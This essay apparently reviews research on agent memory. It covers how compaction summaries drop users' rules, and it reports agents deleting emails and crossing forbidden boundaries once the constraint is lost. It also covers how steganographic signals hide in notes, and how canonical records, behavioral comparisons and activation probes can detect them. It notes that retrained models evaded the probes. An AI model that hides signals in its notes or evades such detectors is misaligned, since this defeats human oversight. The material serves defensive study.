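Most measurements of what summaries lose come from compaction, in which an agent running out of room in its prompt replaces its history with a summary. The agent then reads the summary in its prompt, as it would a memory note.

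In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduce 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to 3,000. Claude could then answer 40 percent of questions about the facts. For the rest, it replied that it didn't have the information and never made up an answer. In another test, they placed 20 project rules in a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. After one round of summarizing, 91 percent of the rules remained, compared with 62 percent after two rounds and 46 percent after three. The model kept working with full confidence and broke the rules that the summaries had dropped.

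Repeated summarizing is especially likely to lose details of specific events. According to *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), three rounds of summaries preserved 62.0 percent of general knowledge, 36.3 percent of corrections to the way the model worked and 31.5 percent of facts about particular events. Hu and colleagues warn that merging memories can remove outliers and exceptions. Agents often write notes to record such exceptions.

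Repeated rewriting can also make a correct lesson wrong. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update a store of lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth pass, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100 to 52.6 percent. When it drew its lessons from all the puzzles in one update, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. One cause of the decline was that rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, so the model used the lesson where it didn't apply.

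Better models delay this decline but don't prevent it. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, its accuracy on similar puzzles rose from 78 to 80 percent and then fell to 68 percent by step 400.

Summaries are particularly likely to lose rules about what an agent must not do. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating at the start of a long task. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarizing prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

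In 44 real coding sessions, 81 percent of users' instructions survived the next summary. Summaries lost 6.2 percent of instructions about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. A signal hidden in the choice of a task detail might therefore survive a summary that drops a user's safety instruction. Task scores may not reflect this loss. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely depended on how early the software summarized, probably because the agents could reread their own files.

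Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17 percent of such instructions on average. They inserted most of the instructions into long, unrelated conversations, and most of the summarizing models were small. In a separate test, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but told it not to act yet. No agent deleted anything before the summary. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

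Other experiments confirm that omitting the rule matters more than summarizing itself. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never crossed a forbidden boundary when the summary kept the constraints, but did so 87 percent of the time when it omitted them. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) varied both the model that wrote the summary and the model that acted on it. Agents broke a rule in 7 to 13 percent of cases with summaries by GLM-5.1 and in 33 to 93 percent with summaries by DeepSeek or Claude models, so the choice of summarizing model mattered more than the choice of agent.

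Keeping the original text avoids most of these losses. In a small experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model recalled 33 to 56 percent of twelve facts from repeated summaries and about 95 percent when it could look up the originals. But keeping the originals is a poor way to sanitize memory, because it also keeps anything the writer hid in them.

### One standard form

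Canonicalization turns every text with the same meaning into one standard form. The result depends only on the content, so the term H(wording given content) is zero. Canonicalizing again changes nothing, so the text can't cycle between wordings as it does with paraphrasing.

No program can do this for free prose in general, but a developer can come close by storing records instead of sentences. Each record has typed fields, each accepting only one kind of value, such as a date or a whole number. Where possible, a field has a closed vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted values. The software sorts entries whose order has no meaning. It also standardizes spacing, capitalization and the different codes that can produce the same visible letter.

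These rules put a definite limit on what a record can carry. A record with six fields and eight permitted values in each can take 8⁶, or 262,144, different forms, so it holds at most

6 × log₂ 8 = 18 bits

The limit covers both the useful and the hidden information in the record. The original export note has 167 characters, or about 100 bits at the rate Roger and Greenblatt measured for ordinary answers.

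Sorting the records removes the information in their order. Ten different records can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so their order can carry log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. Ten 18-bit records hold at most 180 bits, so about 158 remain after sorting. Most of the capacity is in the values and still grows with the number of records, so a developer who wants a firm limit on the whole store also has to limit the number of records.

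### The export note as a record

The original note was:

> The nightly export often fails when the orders table is large. Split the job by region before you start it. Check the totals afterwards, and tell Maria if they differ.

With six fields, it might become:

| Field | Value | Lost from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Job | nightly export | nothing |
| Problem | fails | that it happens often, not always |
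| Condition | large input | that the orders table is the large one |
| Remedy | split by region | that the split comes before the start |
| Check | totals | that the check comes afterwards |
| Contact | Maria | that she needs to hear only if the totals differ |

The version of the note that used the other word in all ten places produces the same record, so the ten bits in those choices are lost. The record also contains no phrasing from the writer or a rewriting model. If the prompt must contain sentences, the software can produce them from a fixed template.

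Some of the losses hardly matter, since an agent can work out that it should check the totals after the export. Others could lead a later agent to message Maria every night, or to split the job because some other table is large. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found the same kind of damage in lessons that had lost their conditions. The developer could add a field for when to contact someone and another for the table involved, but if each had eight possible values, the two fields would raise the limit from 18 to 24 bits.

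The remedy field still holds the 2 bits of free choice among equally good ways to split the job. A developer could remove this choice with a rule that ranks the options in a fixed order, but only after confirming that they are equally good.

Closed vocabularies also fail when something new comes up. A list of contacts won't include a colleague who joined yesterday, and no fixed list will include order 48213 or the path of a file the agent has just created. Such fields have to stay at least partly open. Rounding helps with numbers. If any pause from 20 to 51 seconds works, rounding to the nearest ten leaves only 20, 30, 40 and 50, which reduces the free choice from 5 bits to 2. For file names, the software can check that the file exists, but a choice among 1,000 existing files can still carry almost 10 bits.

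A comment field would undo most of the benefit. At 0.6 bits per character, 200 characters of free text hold about 120 bits, several times the limit for the rest of the record. Without a comment field, agents may lose observations that fit no other field, or put them in a field where they are misleading. One compromise is to keep comments for a person to review and load only the closed fields automatically.

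In practice, a model will also have to fill in the record. It might classify a failure as a crash when a note uses one phrase and as a timeout when it uses another with the same meaning, so the record would still carry some information about the note's wording. A trait of the model could also influence such borderline decisions. The developer can check for inconsistency by having the model convert many paraphrases of one note and counting the different records it produces.

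Zahn and Chana propose a similar format for a different purpose. Each of their knowledge objects holds a subject, a predicate, an object and the fact's source, and is stored in a database outside the prompt. For the drug facts, one might record that a certain drug inhibits a certain protein at a certain concentration. The system answered all the factual questions correctly, including those whose answers the summaries had lost. But a database that keeps every value exactly also keeps anything hidden in an open value, no matter how long it is stored.

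### How much precision does the reader need?

Network engineers faced much the same problem with internet traffic. Fisk and colleagues (2002), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of precision high enough for users but low enough to destroy hidden communication. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the resulting system as routing all traffic through active wardens, which preserve the open communication and disturb anything extraneous or ambiguous.

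Fisk and colleagues concentrated on network protocols because their meaning is objectively defined. If a protocol's rules give a field no meaning, a warden can set it to zero without anyone noticing. How much blurring a viewer will accept in an image is a matter of judgment. Memory records with closed fields are more like network packets, while notes in free prose are more like images.

The idea suggests setting the precision separately for each field. The length of a pause can be accurate to ten seconds, a file path has to be exact, and the order of independent checks doesn't matter. Choosing the precision is harder for an agent's notes than for a protocol, because nobody knows in advance what a later agent will need from a note, while a protocol designer knows what the receiving computer will do with each field.

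Limiting length is a poor substitute for such decisions. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still contained the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent. Yet at Roger and Greenblatt's rate, 15 words, or about 90 characters, can still hold some 50 bits, far more than a hidden signal needs to select a behavior.

The user's rules need to be kept exactly, and the software can store them separately from everything else. Chen left the rules out of the summary and added them back afterward, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a model to extract the users' instructions and append them to the summary, and more than 90 percent of the instructions survived. Copying the user's exact words is unlikely to carry hidden signals from the agent, because the agent didn't write them. If a model extracts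 or rewords the instructions, its output needs the same scrutiny as any other note.

A writer can also adapt to fixed rules. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) proposes filters, called wardens, that change their behavior over time to counter hidden channels in network traffic that adjust to get past them. A developer could change a memory format in the same way, but each change would require converting the old records, which could lose useful information.

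## How would one test whether cleaned memory still changes behavior?

A developer who reads an agent's notes after paraphrasing them or turning them into records may find a wrong file path or a missing condition. But reading can't show whether a hidden influence remains, because the original notes looked harmless too.

People are bad at identifying the hidden side effects of training data, even when they know there is something to find. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), human judges identified the intended effect 21 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. A language model identified it 57 percent of the time. Traits hidden in number lists are even harder to detect. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Cloud and colleagues asked other models to judge their lists and also put the lists in a model's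 prompt as examples, but neither method identified the trait.

### Four memories for one agent

A better test measures what the agent does. The developer runs the same agent on the same tasks with four different memories: the original notes, the cleaned notes, notes that a trusted agent wrote while doing the same earlier work, and no notes at all. The model version, system prompt and tools stay the same, and the software resets the memory after each run. Before the first run, the developer chooses a behavior to count, such as skipping a failing test.

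| Comparison | What a difference shows | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Original and none | Memory affects the behavior | Ordinary useful facts |
| Original and trusted | This writer's notes have an effect of their own | The two agents recorded different facts |
| Original and cleaned | Cleaning changed the effect | Lost facts, new errors, the rewriting model's traits |
| Cleaned and trusted | Some influence remains | Lost facts, the rewriting model's traits |

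Suppose the agent skips a failing test in 10 percent of runs without notes, 12 percent with the trusted notes, 17 percent with the original notes and 12 percent with the cleaned ones. The most natural interpretation is that this writer's notes raised the rate five percentage points above the rate with trusted notes, and that cleaning removed the increase.

But a change in behavior after cleaning could also come from lost facts rather than the removal of a hidden signal. The original notes might have included the correct information that one test fails whenever a certain server is down and that the agent can ignore it. If cleaning dropped this fact, the agent would skip the test less often, even if the notes never contained a hidden signal. If cleaning instead dropped the instructions for repairing a test, the agent might skip it more often, which would mask the effect of removing a real signal.

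*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* describes a test in which a model judged loan applications from summaries that contained no hidden signal, before and after the summaries were aggressively rewritten. Overall accuracy fell only from 69 to 66 percent, but it rose from 71 to 74 percent for applications the model should have accepted and fell from 67 to 59 percent for those it should have rejected. The rewrite had replaced exact sums with vague phrases, and some of the lost details were reasons to refuse a loan. Someone who saw only the shift toward acceptance might have concluded that the rewrite had removed a hidden signal against the applicants.

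A fifth memory helps to separate the two explanations: the trusted agent's notes, cleaned in the same way. If the skipping rate with these notes falls from 12 to 8 percent, then cleaning lowers the rate by about four points whoever wrote the notes. In that case only one point of the five-point drop is specific to the suspect writer:

(17 − 12) − (12 − 8) = 1

The cleaned notes still produce four points more skipping than the cleaned trusted notes, although no effect seemed to remain in the first four memories. The calculation assumes that cleaning removes equally important facts from both sets of notes. To check this, the developer can have a trusted model add the missing facts back in its own words. If the old behavior returns, the facts were probably responsible.

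Replacing a memory can itself disturb an agent. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) controls for this in experiments with robots. When the researchers replaced a robot's stored history with a reconstruction of the same history, it succeeded in 95 of 96 runs. When they inserted a history with the opposite target, the robot went for the wrong target. For notes, the equivalent control is to pass the originals through the cleaning software with rewriting turned off. *ReplayLens* (2026) changes one relationship in a stored history at a time, such as the score attached to an outcome, and measures the agent's later decisions. A similar method could show which notes cause an effect.

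### How many runs it takes

Agents vary from run to run, so a small test can easily miss a difference of five points. The number of runs needed with each memory is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For rates of 17 and 12 percent,

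n = 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.1056) / 0.0025 ≈ 774

Testing four memories therefore takes about 3,100 runs, and testing five takes about 3,900. Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs, such as about 2,880 per memory to tell 14.5 percent from 12 percent. Making several comparisons also increases the chance of a false positive. A standard correction for three comparisons raises the original figure from 774 runs per memory to about 1,030.

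These figures are correct only if runs are independent, and runs that share a memory store are not. If a developer tests one store 774 times, the result applies to that store and may not hold for others cleaned by the same method. If the developer instead uses each store for 20 runs, and results within a store have a correlation of 0.05, the test needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many runs, or about 1,510 per memory, spread over 76 stores.

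A developer usually hopes to find no difference between the cleaned and trusted notes, and showing that requires a different calculation. A test with 80 percent power to detect a five-point difference will miss a real difference of that size one time in five, so a nonsignificant result doesn't establish that the notes are equivalent. If both true rates are 12 percent, it takes about 720 runs per memory to show that they lie within five points of each other, and about 18,100 to show that they lie within one point.

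### Rare and conditional behavior

The behaviors that matter most may be rare. Distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from 0.5 percent takes about 4,700 runs per memory. If a behavior never appears in 774 runs, its true rate is probably below 3/774, or 0.39 percent. At that rate, there could still be almost 390 cases a day in a service with 100,000 daily sessions.

A behavior that appears only under a certain condition is harder to find. Suppose the notes affect the agent only when it works on payment software, which makes up 2 percent of its tasks, and raise the rate of skipped tests there from 12 to 17 percent. A developer who suspects payment software can check by running 774 payment tasks with each memory. Getting 774 payment tasks from an ordinary mix would take about 38,700 runs per memory. A developer who doesn't know the condition has to compare overall rates. If the agent never skips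 tests in other tasks, those rates are 0.34 and 0.24 percent, and telling them apart takes about 45,300 runs per memory. Testing many suspected conditions separately is therefore more efficient than enlarging one mixed test.

### Hidden content as an advantage for some readers

The February 2026 paper that reports the loan experiments, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, also defines steganography through behavior. By its definition, hidden content is what makes a text more useful to those who can decode it than to those who can't. The definition compares a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Each attempts the same task with and without the text:

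I = best score with the text − best score without it

steganographic gap = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel)

Dividing the gap by I(Receiver) gives the share of the benefit that only the Receiver gets. If an agent's notes raise its own success rate from 50 to 80 percent and the Sentinel's from 50 to 70 percent, the gap is 10 points, or a third of the agent's 30-point benefit.

This comparison doesn't require a known distribution of innocent text, as Cachin's statistical test does. It also measures how useful the hidden content is, while capacity measurements count how many bits could get through. Two bits that select the right behavior could produce a larger gap than a long message that doesn't help.

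The researchers built the hidden content themselves. In one experiment, they gave the Receiver plain reasoning and enciphered part of the Sentinel's copy. The normalized gap rose from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them enciphered. They also trained models to reason with code words. The gap was 0.92 between a model with a large codebook and one with no code, and about zero between identical models.

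That zero is a problem for agent memory. If a signal works because of something in the reader's own parameters, a Sentinel with the same parameters responds to it too, and the gap disappears. A Sentinel from another model family avoids this, but it may interpret the notes less accurately for reasons unrelated to hidden encoding. In the loan experiments, the Sentinel was right only 48 percent of the time on summaries in an unfamiliar style. Its accuracy rose to 65 percent when it first rewrote each summary in its own style. Much of the original gap therefore came from the format.

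The gap was between 27 and 52 points for the six signals that the researchers had planted in loan summaries, large enough to detect all of them. After the aggressive rewrite, it fell to 13 points or less for the four signals in formatting and wording, but was 42 and 30 points for the two in meaning.

A text can be harmful even when the gap is zero. In another experiment, a model learned to convey a loan decision through the tone of its summary. An untrained model could use the tone equally well, and both reached 88 percent accuracy, so the signal isn't steganography under the definition. A trait signal in memory might likewise change an agent's choices without improving its score on any task. The comparison of memories could still detect that change if it measures the right behavior.

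The researchers prove that, for any finite list of test tasks, some hidden message produces a gap only on a task outside the list. A message may also be useless until the reader combines it with a fact missing from the test, such as whether anyone is evaluating the agent. The proofs rely on a secret key that writer and reader share, so they apply better to a deliberate code than to an accidental habit of phrasing. Adding tasks can still reduce the set of messages that escape the test, and never enlarges it.

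### Turning a dataset into a readable prompt

All these comparisons require someone to choose a behavior or task. SALVE, a method published in September 2026, searches for a trait without needing it specified in advance. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, it identified the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 runs.

SALVE fits an artificial prompt of 128 vectors to 10,000 examples, puts it in place of the system prompt and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. It builds the answer one sentence at a time, trying 64 continuations in each round and keeping the four resulting prompts that best predict 256 of the examples. It recovered a prompt that described "a profound love for cats" from number lists written by a cat-loving teacher model. When the researchers used the recovered prompts as system prompts, the model named the right animal 88 percent of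 the time, compared with about 5 percent under its default prompt. A run requires access to the model's weights and takes about an hour and a half on one data-center GPU.

SALVE often found the trait even in lists that barely changed the students trained on them. When the researchers mixed in unbiased numbers, SALVE generally stopped naming the animal at about the point when students stopped acquiring the preference. It also worked on 25,000 pairs of ordinary answers selected to make a model flatter users or become misaligned. For almost all models tested, at least one run in three produced a prompt that revealed the trait. Random pairs almost always produced generic prompts.

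The method did much worse when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector, identifying the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the search found a prompt that named the animal but rejected it for another prompt that fitted the data better. The 22-of-108 result is probably the better guide for an agent that acquired its trait in training, because there is no original prompt to recover. Recovered prompts can also include invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in one that revealed flattery.

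A single memory file is probably too small for SALVE. A 20-kilobyte file holds about 120 notes as long as the one about the nightly export, and an artificial prompt with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers could memorize them. If each note carried as weak a signal as the number lists in the invented example, the total signal would be 1.2, less than the random variation of about 1.5. SALVE would be more likely to describe the project than the trait. A developer could pool thousands of notes by the same writer, or have the writer produce them on invented tasks.

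### Finding what ten datasets have in common

In October 2026, Egan and colleagues published STIFLE, another method for unknown traits. One teacher writes ten datasets of 10,000 examples on different tasks, such as continuing number lists, writing code and summarizing news. The researchers train a separate copy of the same model on each dataset. The copies learn different skills, but the teacher's trait should change them all in much the same way.

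If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the ten changes vary around it, the estimated trait direction is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄

This roughly divides each average change by its variance. Suppose the change along the trait direction averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, while the change along a skill direction averages 3 with a variance of 2.25. The plain average points mostly toward the skill, but after the division the trait scores 100 and the skill about 1.3.

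To test this, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. In every task where they measured performance, they found a removal strength that eliminated the animal preference without harming performance. To find out what an unknown direction represents, they subtracted it several times over. The overcorrected model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, and stronger subtraction made it produce gibberish.

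STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the trait affects all the datasets consistently and the tasks do not depend on it. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model and leave traits that appear only under certain conditions to future work.

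The method needs 100,000 examples and ten training runs, so it can't be used on a few kilobytes of notes. A developer could use it to test the agent that wrote the notes, if they can have that agent generate the datasets and can train a model with the same base. If the developer has already trained a model on pooled notes, the method of Amjith and colleagues may be easier. It looks for the trait in how training changed that model's weights, by comparing the change with directions that represent words in the base model, and it doesn't need the training data.

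### Looking inside the model

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a test that a developer could run before training a model on notes. The developer averages a model's activations over the candidate data, then adds that average to the activations of an unmodified model while it answers test questions. If the answers show unwanted behavior, training on the data might produce it too. The test requires no training, so it could run on 120 notes, but the developer would need access to the model's activations.

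But with so few notes, the average would mostly reflect what the notes are about. Subtracting the average for a trusted agent's notes on the same work could remove some of this effect. Even with 30,000 number lists, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found no trace of the teacher's trait in the activations it examined. It found a trace in the gradients, the weight changes that the lists would cause at the start of training, but only tested this for teachers whose trait came from steering. The test questions in *From Data to Behavior* also have to cover the right risk, so this method doesn't fully solve the problem of an unknown trait.

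Other detectors check whether a model is preparing a hidden message. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to hide a 32-bit secret from the prompt in an ordinary-looking reply. The models encoded about 97 percent of the bits correctly. The researchers then trained probes, which are small programs, to predict the secret from a model's activations. The researchers flagged a model if the secret was easier to predict from its activations than from those of the unmodified version at every layer they checked.

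A simple linear probe and a more flexible one each caught four of the five models. They missed different models, so together they caught all five. Each probe's threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent, so flagging a model when either probe exceeds its threshold could raise that rate to as much as 10 percent. Westphal and colleagues set the thresholds on unmodified models, which leaves open how often the probes would flag a model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose. They also found that further training could keep both probes from detecting the models, and that a specially designed set of prompts made the models detectable again.

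Probes require access to the model's activations, an unmodified version for comparison and many test prompts with known secrets. An earlier study, *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), found a clearer difference between modified and unmodified models when the tester knew the encoding scheme. Because the test prompts supply the data, a developer could use probes on an agent that might have learned a deliberate code, even if its memory store is small. But this kind of probe can't detect an accidental trait signal, because there is no secret message to predict.
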